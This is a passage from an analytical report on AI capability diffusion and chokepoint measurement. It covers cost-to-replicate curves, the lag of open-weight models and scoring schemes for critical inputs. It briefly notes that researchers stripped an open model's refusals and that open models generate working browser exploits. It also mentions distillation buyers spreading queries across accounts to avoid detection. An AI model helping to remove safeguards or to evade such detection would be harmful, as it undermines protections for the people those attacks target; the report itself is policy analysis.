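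One failure can also make others less likely, for example if a leak at one company prompts the others to tighten their security. Failures then coincide less often than they would if they were independent. If each actor's overall risk is still 5 per cent, this raises the chance of at least one failure, up to a maximum of 25 per cent for 5 actors and 100 per cent for 30.

Correlated failures can help or hurt the controller, depending on what each failure does. If one leak puts the model's parameters on the internet for everyone, a second leak of an equally capable model adds little, so the controller is better off if the failures happen together. If each failure causes separate damage, such as an attack on a different hospital, correlation doesn't change the expected number of failures, which is 1.5 a year among 30 actors. But in the example with bad years, about 12 of the 30 fail in the same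 year, when hospitals and police are least able to cope.

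## How fast does the cost of reproducing an AI capability fall?

Any count of the developers who can build a given model goes out of date, because the model gets cheaper to reproduce. The *cost-to-replicate curve* shows the cost, at each date, of building a model that reaches a fixed capability level. An AI developer that waits a year may pay a tenth as much to reach the same level, whereas a metal refinery costs about as much to build next year as this year, so an entrant to refining gains little by waiting.

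The simplest curve assumes that the cost falls by the same factor, *g*, every year. If the capability cost *C₀* when somebody first built it, then after *t* years it costs:

C(*t*) = *C₀* / *g*^*t*

If a capability costs *C₀* at first and its cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, a developer with a budget of *B* can afford it after ln(*C₀*/*B*) / ln(*g*) years. For example, if the capability costs $100 million at first and the developer has $1 million, the wait is about 4.2 years if *g* is 3, two years if it is 10 and 1.2 years if it is 50. Raising *g* from 3 to 10 shortens the wait by more than two years, while raising it from 10 to 50 shortens it by only about ten months, so an analyst who is sure that *g* is at least 10 doesn't gain much by measuring it exactly.

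By the same formula, a control that multiplies the target's cost by *m* delays the target by ln(*m*) / ln(*g*) years. Doubling the cost of training delays the target by about seven and a half months if *g* is 3 and less than four months if it is 10.

### Why the cost falls

The cost falls because computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year and training efficiency about 3-fold. These gains multiply because the developer needs a third as many calculations and pays less for each one. *g* is therefore about 3.9, and the $100 million capability costs $1 million after 3.4 years.

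Two older cases fit this rate. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall in four years, or about 3.8-fold a year. They also report that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing in 2020, and that the company Mosaic claimed to match it two years later for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

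A chip control mainly affects the savings from better chips, which are smaller than the savings from better training methods. If the target's chips stopped improving altogether, it would miss a 2.2-fold saving over three years, but better methods would still cut its costs 27-fold. The control can also make existing chips more expensive or limit how many the target gets, but it doesn't stop the target from reading about training methods.

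A developer can also save money through *distillation*, which means sending an existing model a large number of questions, recording the answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. In a hypothetical case, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) at $25 per million tokens would cost $50,000, which is very little compared with the cost of a training run. The developer still needs a decent model of its own to start from.

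Distillation doesn't fit a constant *g* well, because it is impossible until somebody lets customers use the better model, and then it may cut the cost sharply within weeks. The controller can try to prevent it by refusing suspicious customers or keeping its best model to itself, although a buyer who spreads its questions over many accounts is hard to spot.

### From the cost to the number of actors

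To turn the curve into a number of actors, the analyst needs to know how many organisations would pay each price. Suppose five would pay $100 million for the capability, 50 would pay $10 million and 500 would pay $1 million. Here the number of buyers rises in proportion as the price falls. More generally, let the number rise by a factor of 10^*k* for each tenfold fall in price, so that *k* is 1 in this example. After *t* years the price has fallen by a factor of *g*^*t*, and the number of organisations that can afford the capability is:

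N(*t*) = N₀ × *g*^(*k* × *t*)

| Years after the first model | *g* = 3, *k* = 1 | *g* = 10, *k* = 1 | *g* = 3, *k* = 0.5 | *g* = 10, *k* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 15 | 50 | 9 | 16 |
| 2 | 45 | 500 | 15 | 50 |
| 3 | 135 | 5,000 | 26 | 158 |

Halving *k* has the same effect as replacing *g* with its square root, so a poor guess about budgets can distort the forecast as much as a poor guess about technology. Nobody seems to have measured *k* for AI. The available evidence covers only the top of the distribution, which is very uneven. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a $100 million training run would cost about as much as one day of that spending. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic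 do.

A bank that could afford a $10 million training run has no reason to pay for one if it can rent an equally good model or download one for free. The numbers in the table are therefore upper limits on how many organisations will train a model, and they are most useful for a capability that nobody will sell.

### Estimates of the yearly factor

The figure of 3 for training efficiency comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, which uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining. Later estimates are mostly higher and much less certain.

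Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to compare models that had taken different tests. They fitted a statistical model to 1,324 scores, from 179 AI models on 38 tests, which gives every AI model a place on one capability scale. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation:

capability = *k* × ln(FLOP) + *b*

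In this equation, *k* is the gain from extra computation (a different *k* from the one for budgets), and *b* measures how good the training method is. With a better method, a developer can reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computation needed falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b* / *k*).

Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes that Meta trained in the same way. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. For the models with the best training methods at each date, the factor was about 9.

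The estimate is fragile because *k* is in the denominator of an exponent and is estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 models give a *k* of 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues can't explain the difference. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. Their full range for leading models runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. They also had too little data to test whether the factor is the same for small and large training runs.

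They left out distilled models, because a distilled model benefits from computation that its own final training run doesn't include. That makes sense for measuring progress in methods. But it is a serious omission for a government asking how soon others will reproduce a capability, since copying from a better model is one way they will do it.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes closer to what a controller wants to know. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its post covers models from 2023 to 2025 and also counts gains made after pretraining. For each capability level, it fits a line over time to the computation used by models that reached the level with less than any earlier model. The average of these lines, with weights chosen by judgement, is a 60-fold fall in computation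 a year, and the median is 16-fold. MIRI expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

The method follows the cheapest model at each date because comparing two arbitrarily chosen models can be very misleading. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 and Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model. Epoch AI scores them within two points of each other on its capability index but estimates that Grok 4 took about 100 times as much computation, though its figure for Grok 4 is speculative. A developer can use far more computation than necessary and still produce a good model. If the first model to reach a level was wasteful, some of the later fall in cost comes only from removing that waste.

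Estimates of this kind are also pushed upwards because later developers know which tests people will use and can train their models to do well on them. Newer models also tend to work through a problem at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. A 60-fold rate is therefore a poor basis for projecting far ahead. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. Under the earlier assumption about chips, matching it two years later would take 750 H100s for 90 days if the computation needed fell 3-fold a year, 190 at 6-fold, 17 at 20-fold and two at 60-fold.

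| Estimate | Yearly fall in training computation | Range | Years from $100 million to $1 million, if computing also gets 1.3 times cheaper a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and others (2024), pretraining | 3-fold | – | 3.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 2.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, best training methods | 9-fold | 3 to 40 | 1.9 |
| MIRI, median of the fitted lines | 16-fold | – | 1.5 |
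| MIRI, expectation for the next year | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 1.4 |
| MIRI, weighted average of the lines | 60-fold | – | 1.1 |

The higher figures mostly measure something different from the lower ones. Ho and others in 2024 measured how fast pretraining methods improved, while MIRI measured how fast the cheapest way of reaching an old capability level improved, which is faster because developers who are catching up can copy the leaders. Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Ho's co-authors on the 2025 paper, agreed in an exchange about MIRI's post that 3 is too low for catching up. For a control on a fixed capability, a *g* of 10 to 20 seems a reasonable central guess over a year or two, with 3 or 4 as the slow case.

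### Training a model and using one

The cost of training a model is easy to confuse with the price of using one. Someone who wants a few answers pays the price of use, which depends on electricity, chips, the seller's profit and the length of the task. The cost of training matters to those who can't get access to a model and have to train their own. Both have been falling, but an analyst can't infer how far one has fallen from the drop in the other.

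*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the cost of running models in tests on simulated computer networks in July 2026. A long run cost roughly $85 with either of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's run was about 70 times cheaper than Anthropic's, but it got less far into the network, and its price does not show what DeepSeek paid to train the model.

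Using a trained model can be cheap, even for dangerous tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. An attacker with that budget could not afford to reproduce the model even as the cost falls, so their access depends on whether someone else has paid to train it and made it available.

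### Wider access and a moving frontier

According to Pilz and colleagues, cheaper computing and better training methods each affect the gap between rich and poor developers in two ways. The *access effect* is that more people can afford a given capability. The *performance effect* is that every budget, including the largest, buys a better model than before.

Suppose a large company spends $1 billion on a training run, a smaller one spends $10 million, and *g* is 10. The large company has just built a model with capability X, which takes the full $1 billion. Two years later, the smaller company can build a model with X too. By then, the large company's $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start. If neither changes its budget, the smaller company stays two years behind for as long as costs keep falling at that rate.

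Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold. If the large company in the example quadruples its spending each year instead of keeping it constant, its training run after two years would have cost $1.6 trillion at the starting prices, and the smaller company, still spending $10 million, would need another 3.2 years to match it. The smaller company still gets X on the same date, but its lag behind the leader grows from two years to more than three.

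A control can therefore fail at one goal while succeeding at another. It kept X from spreading for only two years, but the controller's own companies are further ahead than when the control began.

Pilz and colleagues name several conditions that change this pattern. One is a ceiling on performance. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader gains almost nothing from extra spending and everyone else catches up. In contests such as stock trading, however, a slight lead can bring most of the rewards, so a small advantage is worth defending even near a ceiling.

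Leaders may also have a higher *g* than their followers, because they no longer publish what they learn. OpenAI described the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but said almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. However, leaders can use their better models to defend people against attacks that use older models, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works in biology, where even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design.

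### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models offer a rough check on the curve, because their developers usually have less money than the leaders. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) measure the lag by finding how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's score.

| Measurement | What the models did | Lag in months |
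| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many tests combined | 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Many tests combined | 4 |
| AISI, open models released January to September 2025 | Breaking into computer systems | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Breaking into computer systems | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Breaking into computer systems | 6 to 7 |

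These lags are shorter than the curve predicts. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2026, took about an eleventh as much computation as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. The two models score within two points of each other. A developer with a tenth of the computation should trail by about 15 months if methods improve 6-fold a year, and by about nine months if they improve 20-fold. Methods would have to improve 1,000-fold a year to explain a four-month lag.

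A factor of 1,000 is implausible, so something else must shorten the lag. Followers may be learning from the leaders' outputs, and the leaders may not use their largest possible training run for each model they release. The tests may also overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A lag of nearly eight months would be close to what a 20-fold rate predicts, though the match may be a coincidence. However, private testers sometimes use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting could make those models score below their actual ability.

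The lag in months also differs from the gap in scores between open models and the best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index run by the company Artificial Analysis, the same as a closed model 3.4 months older. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 at the time. When a closed developer makes a sudden advance, the gap in scores grows at once, but the lag in months grows only if open models then take longer than usual to match the advance. The lag is the measure to use for a control on a fixed capability, and the gap in scores is the one for a control meant to preserve a lead.

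AISI tested one dangerous skill, hacking. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

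AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large advance that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the open model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Chrome browser's code in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out in August, which suggests a lag of about four months on this one test. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open ones, but Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for the same model, six to seven months, isn't much longer.

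Once a developer publishes a model's weights, obtaining the capability costs almost nothing. Users pay only for the computing to run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. The model's safeguards are also fragile. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of its other abilities. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier, so the cost of running a model may not limit users for long.

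Most actors can get a capability from a published model before they could afford to train it themselves. Take the $100 million capability again, with a *g* of 20. Reproducing it costs $37 million after four months and $17 million after seven. If an open-weight model reaches the same level in that period, everyone with a smaller budget can download the capability instead of training it. The number of actors with the capability then jumps from a handful to anyone with enough chips, whatever *k* is.

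The jump depends on a few companies, however. If Z.ai, DeepSeek and a couple of others stopped publishing their best models, other actors would have to wait for the cost to fall along the curve, which could add a year or more for those with small budgets. A controller that wants to slow the spread of a fixed capability might gain more by persuading those companies to stop publishing than by raising the price of chips.

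Published weights also reduce the cost of reproducing later capabilities. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, in which developers teach a finished base model new skills. Anyone can download a published base model and try the same thing. Reproducing GLM-5.3's hacking skill would then cost only as much as the post-training, so an estimate that includes training the base model would be too high.

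### What the curve leaves out

These estimates normally count only the cost of computing for one successful training run. A developer also has to pay for staff, experiments, failed attempts and data collection. These other costs don't fall by a factor of *g* each year, and some may rise.

Suppose the run costs $100 million at first and everything else costs $20 million a year, with *g* at 10. After two years the run costs $1 million, but the whole project costs $21 million. If five organisations could afford the original $120 million, and the number of buyers again rises in inverse proportion to the price, about 29 can now afford the project, compared with 500 under the simple curve. Such fixed costs are probably the main reason to distrust forecasts of thousands of independent developers, although they don't slow someone who downloads a model.

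Staff are hard to price because spending more money doesn't produce them quickly. Pilz and colleagues point out that training on a very large number of linked chips is a difficult engineering problem, and having the chips doesn't guarantee a good model. Data can also be a barrier. Epoch AI finds that the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown about threefold a year since 2022, so a newcomer has to gather more data than earlier developers did. For a specialised skill such as designing a drug, the useful data may belong to a few companies that won't sell it.

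*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that much of the work of finding better training methods is ordinary research and programming, which AI systems may take over relatively early. If they do, the rate *g* could rise well above any figure measured so far, and staff costs could fall.

Finally, the curve begins after a developer has already found out how to build the capability. That developer also paid for the ideas that failed, while a follower may learn the working method from a published paper or a competitor's model. When the leaders keep a method secret, followers have to rediscover it or hire someone who knows it. Pilz and colleagues think secret methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. An analyst who suspects that a capability depends on a secret method should take the date the curve gives and add the time a follower would need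 to rediscover the method or hire people who know it.

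## Can the measures be combined into one score?

The American government's list of critical minerals has 60 entries, and a minister with money for five projects would like a single number for each mineral. Several recent schemes try to combine shares, substitutes and replacement times into one score or grade, but they do so in different ways.

### Three schemes

Krishnan proposes a Chokepoint Exposure Index, the percentage of American GDP at risk because an adversary could withhold inputs. An input counts only if it passes his three filters: concentration (over 40 per cent of supply), control by an adversary, and scarce alternatives (with switching times over 12 months). For each input *j* that passes, the analyst multiplies four numbers, then adds up the results and divides by GDP:

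index = (1 / GDP) × Σ (*Pⱼ* × *Lⱼ* × *Dⱼ* × *Sⱼ*)

*P* is the probability that the adversary will withhold the input, which is higher if it has done so before. *D* is the output lost directly. *S* runs from near 0 for an input that users can easily replace to 1 for one with no alternatives. *L* scales up the direct loss to include its effects on other industries, using official tables of what each industry buys from the others. If every industry spent half its revenue on other industries' products, a dollar of final sales would involve two dollars of output (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …). With invented numbers, an input with a *D* of $10 billion, an *L* of 2, a *P* of 0.5 and an *S* of 0.8 would add $8 billion, or about 0.03 per cent of a $30 trillion economy.

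Krishnan guesses that the true total is 3 to 4 per cent of GDP, and he wants it below 2 per cent. He calls the guess an order-of-magnitude estimate and shows no calculation. Clayton and colleagues expect the United States to lose 0.2 per cent of national income in the medium run if China stopped selling it anything. Krishnan's guess is at least 15 times as large, but it covers the first months.

The formula also needs correcting before use. Krishnan takes *L* from the table's column totals. In the usual layout, these measure activity at an input's own suppliers, such as the power stations behind gallium. A cut-off mainly hurts the input's customers, such as radar makers, which appear along the rows. Adding up the inputs can also count the same loss twice. If a radar needs both gallium and rare-earth magnets, losing either stops production, but the index counts the lost radar under each.

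*Critical Conditions* (Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki, 2026), an essay from Stanford's Hoover Institution, uses a four-layer rubric instead of a formula. Analysts first map where a good comes from and who uses it. They then ask whether an adversary could withhold it directly, and whether one could disrupt its supply indirectly by coercing or sabotaging another supplier country. The fourth layer is adaptive capacity, meaning how readily supply and demand would adjust. Analysts grade each layer and then choose an overall grade by judgement, on the presumption that most inputs deserve a low or medium one.

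The essay grades three examples, including LOGINK, a logistics data platform that China's transport ministry runs and offers free to foreign ports. A high grade is bad in every layer except adaptive capacity, where it is good.

| Layer | Gallium | LOGINK | Copper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geographic mapping | High | Medium-high | Low |
| Direct dependency | High | High | Low-medium |
| Indirect dependency | Low | High | Low-medium |
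| Adaptive capacity | Medium | Low-medium | High |
| Overall | Medium, trending higher | High | Low |

Bromley and colleagues give gallium only a medium grade, despite China's near-monopoly, because they found no public evidence that the Chinese restrictions had stopped any defence production. They treat what happened after an earlier restriction as the strongest evidence available, and conclude that markets adapted better than you would expect from how concentrated supply is.

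The essay's examples can't show whether judgement does better than a plain average. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, with adaptive capacity reversed, the average is 2.25 for gallium, 2.75 for LOGINK and 1.25 for copper, which ranks them in the same order as the essay did.

The third scheme scores countries instead of inputs. *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (Kancs, 2026) measures how well 28 European members of NATO could replace and sustain military equipment in a long crisis. The index places 25 indicators on a scale from 0 to 1 and groups them into four components: the wider economy, the resilience of supply chains, the defence industry, and logistics. The supply-chain component includes supplier concentration and substitutability, and the defence-industry component includes production lead times. A country's score is the simple average of the four components.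 Germany has the highest score, 0.759, and Montenegro the lowest, 0.471.

Kancs then simulates a break-up of international supply chains. Poorer substitutability causes 26 per cent of the average fall in the score, and supplier concentration causes 6 per cent. That seems to support the case against relying on market share, but the result depends on the size of the simulated shock to each indicator, which Kancs set from earlier studies. In the only outside check of the supply-chain component, Kancs expected it to rise with a European measure of trade integration, but it fell slightly. Kancs considers that measure a poor match.

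### Averages, products and weakest links

Averaging the measures lets a good result on one make up for a bad result on another, which is a mistake if a control needs every condition to hold. Suppose an analyst scores two inputs on three measures, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (dangerous).

| | Controlled share | Lack of substitutes | Slowness of new supply | Average | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
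| Input X | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Input Y | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Averaging the scores makes X the stronger chokepoint, while multiplying them makes Y stronger. Multiplying is closer to how a control works here, because X's users would switch to a substitute and barely notice, even though nearly all of its supply would disappear for years.

Real rankings can reverse in the same way. Kancs argues that the weakest component can hold back a country's whole defence effort, but still averages the four components. On that average, Denmark (0.691) ranks just above Spain (0.689). Denmark's weakest component is logistics, at 0.474, while Spain's is its economy, at 0.596. Spain would rank above Denmark if the score were either the weakest component or the product of all four.

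Multiplying the measures into one score requires scales with a true zero. Suppose one input scores 5, 2 and 5 on the three measures, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and another scores 3, 4 and 4. Their products are 50 and 48. If the analyst relabels the scale 0 to 4, the scores become 4, 1 and 4 for the first input and 2, 3 and 3 for the second. The products become 16 and 18, so the ranking reverses although neither input has changed.

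Krishnan's second index, which combines the six-month supply responses of nine goods, does emphasize the weakest link. It uses a harmonic mean, which low values dominate (with equal weights, it is the number of items divided by the sum of their reciprocals). But a single zero makes the mean zero, so he leaves out the four worst goods and reports 0.045 for the other five. Equal weights and responses of 0.05 for shells, Javelin missiles and magnets, 0.02 for power transformers and 2.30 for N95 masks reproduce that figure.

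Two of the goods he drops, gallium with germanium (0.01) and advanced logic chips (0.02), aren't zero. Putting them back lowers the index from 0.045 to 0.027. Putting back Stinger missiles, which the United States couldn't make at all in the first six months, lowers it to zero. The 0.045 figure also uses responses from before his adjustment for price rises. That adjustment reduces masks and transformers to zero as well. The index therefore leaves out most of the weakest links, although he designed it to show the weakest one.

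Often the quantities can be combined directly, without an abstract score. The shortfall formula (controlled share × months until replacement − stock cover) gives the answer in months of supply, which a factory manager can check. Krishnan's formula has no separate term for stocks, so the first remedy he proposes, a 12-month stockpile, would leave the index unchanged unless the analyst remembered to reduce *D*.

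### Cut-offs, production steps and weights

A cut-off is quick to apply and keeps the list short, but it doesn't show how far a value is above or below the line. A country with 41 per cent of supply passes Krishnan's first filter, as does one with 99 per cent, while one with 39 per cent fails. A switching time of 13 months counts the same as one of ten years.

Krishnan also gives two versions of the concentration test. His definition requires a share above 40 per cent, but his instructions for the calculation use an HHI above 2,500. If one country has 45 per cent of a market and 55 others have 1 per cent each, the HHI is 2,080, so the input passes the first test but fails the second. The 2,500 mark is also out of date. American merger authorities lowered it to 1,800 in 2023, as Akimitsu (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in the AI supply chain.

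The adversary filter causes the largest omission. According to Akimitsu, 92 per cent of leading-edge logic chip manufacturing is in Taiwan. Taiwan isn't an American adversary, so dependence on it adds nothing to Krishnan's index, although he names this dependence as a weakness. Bromley and colleagues would catch it in their third layer, which covers whether an adversary claims the supplier's territory or could blockade its exports.

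A sliding scale avoids the sudden jump. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, scores substitutes, time to replace, supplier concentration and switching costs separately from 1 to 5, with the meaning of each score fixed in advance. For time to replace, 3 means 6 to 12 months, 4 means one to three years, and 5 means longer or perhaps never. The analyst justifies each score in a sentence or two and states their confidence in it. Sim and colleagues argue that switching costs and practical know-how don't have stable, comparable numbers, and that inventing them would add error.

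Any score also depends on which production step the analyst examines. According to Akimitsu, the Democratic Republic of the Congo mined 73 per cent of the world's cobalt in 2025, but China refined 79 per cent of the world's supply in 2024. Copper's HHI is below the merger authorities' threshold at the mine (1,206) and above it at the refinery (2,584). A less visible step in gallium production is the supply of the special resin that plants use to extract the metal. Bromley and colleagues report that China also controls about 90 per cent of this resin, so a new gallium plant in Greece or Australia could still depend on China. If every step is essential, a product's score should be based on the step that is hardest to replace.

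Nobody has a good way to choose weights. Kancs weights the four components equally, but they don't affect the score equally. Across the 28 countries, the supply-chain component varies by only 0.11, while the defence-industry component varies by 0.57. The defence-industry component therefore has about five times as much effect on the differences between countries' scores, and the measures of concentration and substitutes hardly affect the ranking. Statisticians could in principle estimate weights from past cut-offs, but half a dozen well-documented cases are too few, especially since the worst threats never became cut-offs.

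### A market at rest

A commenter on Krishnan's ChinaTalk essay raises a more basic objection, that a chokepoint score "measures market structure at rest" and leaves out what happens once a control starts. In the commenter's example, China might hold over 70 per cent of both medicine ingredients and packaged chips, but the ingredients spoil and need continuous production, while buyers can store chips for years. The commenter also says that analysts miss the Chinese inputs in an alternative supplier's product.

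This is partly unfair to Krishnan, since his third filter covers switching times and *P* depends on what adversaries have done before. But the inputs to his formula are all fixed numbers, so *S* cannot fall as engineers find substitutes, and *P* cannot change because a target has built up stocks.

Krishnan would reply that the number is public. He wants an independent office, modelled on the agency that publishes American employment figures, to calculate the index every quarter from open data so that anyone can check it. Akimitsu's HHI for high-bandwidth memory shows how this could work. It was 4,174 on 2025 shares, and anyone can use the rounded shares for the second quarter of 2026 (50, 33 and 18 per cent) to calculate that it has fallen to about 3,900.

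Checking the score's arithmetic is easier than checking whether it predicts anything. To allow the second check, the office would have to publish a dated forecast, such as the price rise or the number of idle factories to expect six months into a control. Krishnan says analysts could calculate his index back to 2000, which would be a useful test because they could see whether it would have ranked magnets above gallium before China restricted both.

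Bromley and colleagues come closer to a forecast by listing events that would raise gallium's grade to high. These include China's suspension of its export ban lapsing in November 2026, defence contractors reporting delays, and no pilot-scale production of the extraction resin outside China by 2028. An outsider can check each of these without knowing how they weighed their four layers.

### A profile of three AI cases

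A profile lists the measures side by side instead of combining them into a score. Akimitsu labels every figure by how directly it was observed, from an official count down to a stand-in for the real quantity. The profile below reduces these labels to three. "Measured" means a count or a test result, "estimated" means a forecast, an inference or a report from unnamed sources, and "unknown" means no good public figure exists.

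The first two cases are EUV lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, and in both the target is China's AI chip industry. The third is a fixed level of skill at turning software flaws into working attacks, the level Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed in April 2026. In that case the controller is the United States, acting through its AI developers, and the target is anyone else who wants the skill.

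| | EUV lithography machines | High-bandwidth memory | A fixed level of hacking skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled share | Measured: 100% of machines on sale | Measured: three firms outside China take nearly all revenue. Unknown: how much reaches China unofficially | Estimated: nearly all in April 2026, almost none from August |
| Substitutes | Estimated: older machines, at a higher cost per chip | Unknown: how much performance a processor loses with older memory | Measured on one test: an open-weight model did almost as well |
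| Demand | Unknown: China has never been able to buy a machine | Estimated: weak response to price, since some buyers pay several times the normal price | Unknown: what attackers would pay |
| Entry | Estimated: one Chinese prototype, with no working chip reported | Estimated: one Chinese firm, with a yield of 20–30% | Unknown: how many developers could train such a model |
| Time | Estimated: between 2028 and about 2041 | Estimated: two years to first output. Unknown: time to adequate supply | Estimated: 4 to 7 months |

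EUV lithography has an HHI of 10,000 because ASML is the only maker, and memory has an HHI of less than half that. The Dutch government alone can withhold every new EUV machine, but no single government can do the same for memory. South Korean firms have about four-fifths of memory sales and the American firm Micron has the rest. If the United States acted alone and its rules bound only Micron, it would control less than a fifth of sales. If South Korea joined, the controlled share would be close to 100 per cent, as it is for lithography, but memory's HHI would be unchanged.

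For the hacking skill, the answer depends on what the analyst counts. American organisations released 41 per cent of the frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample, but that doesn't show who has this skill. In April 2026 two American companies seem to have been alone at this level. By August the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test on the Chrome browser. In a case study, Sim and colleagues judge Singapore extremely exposed if it wants to train frontier models, but only moderately exposed if it wants to use them, partly because it can adapt open models.

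All three controls therefore began with a controlled share near 100 per cent, or could reach one with allies, and they differ mainly in how long that share lasts. On Sim and colleagues' scale, time to replace would score 5 for lithography, at least 4 for memory and 2 for the hacking skill. Averaging each score with a 5 for concentration gives 5, at least 4.5 and 3.5, which makes the controls look fairly similar. But the wait for lithography is ten years, 30 times as long as the four months for the hacking skill.

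A single score also requires the analyst to fill in the unknown cells. On a scale from 1 to 5, the value chosen for one unknown row out of five can move the average by up to 0.8, enough to reverse the ranking of lithography and memory. A profile leaves the gap visible and shows which missing fact is worth looking for. For memory, that fact is the time to adequate supply, which depends on how quickly CXMT raises its yield, and new reports could settle it within a year. For lithography, better information on demand would change little, because no alternative source is likely for years.

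A government can then read the row that fits its aim. If Washington wants to keep Chinese chip makers several years behind, the time row is encouraging for lithography and doubtful for memory. If it wants to stop the hacking skill from spreading, the third column shows that the control has already failed. If it only wanted to give software companies time to fix their flaws before attackers had the same tools, four months may have been enough for some.
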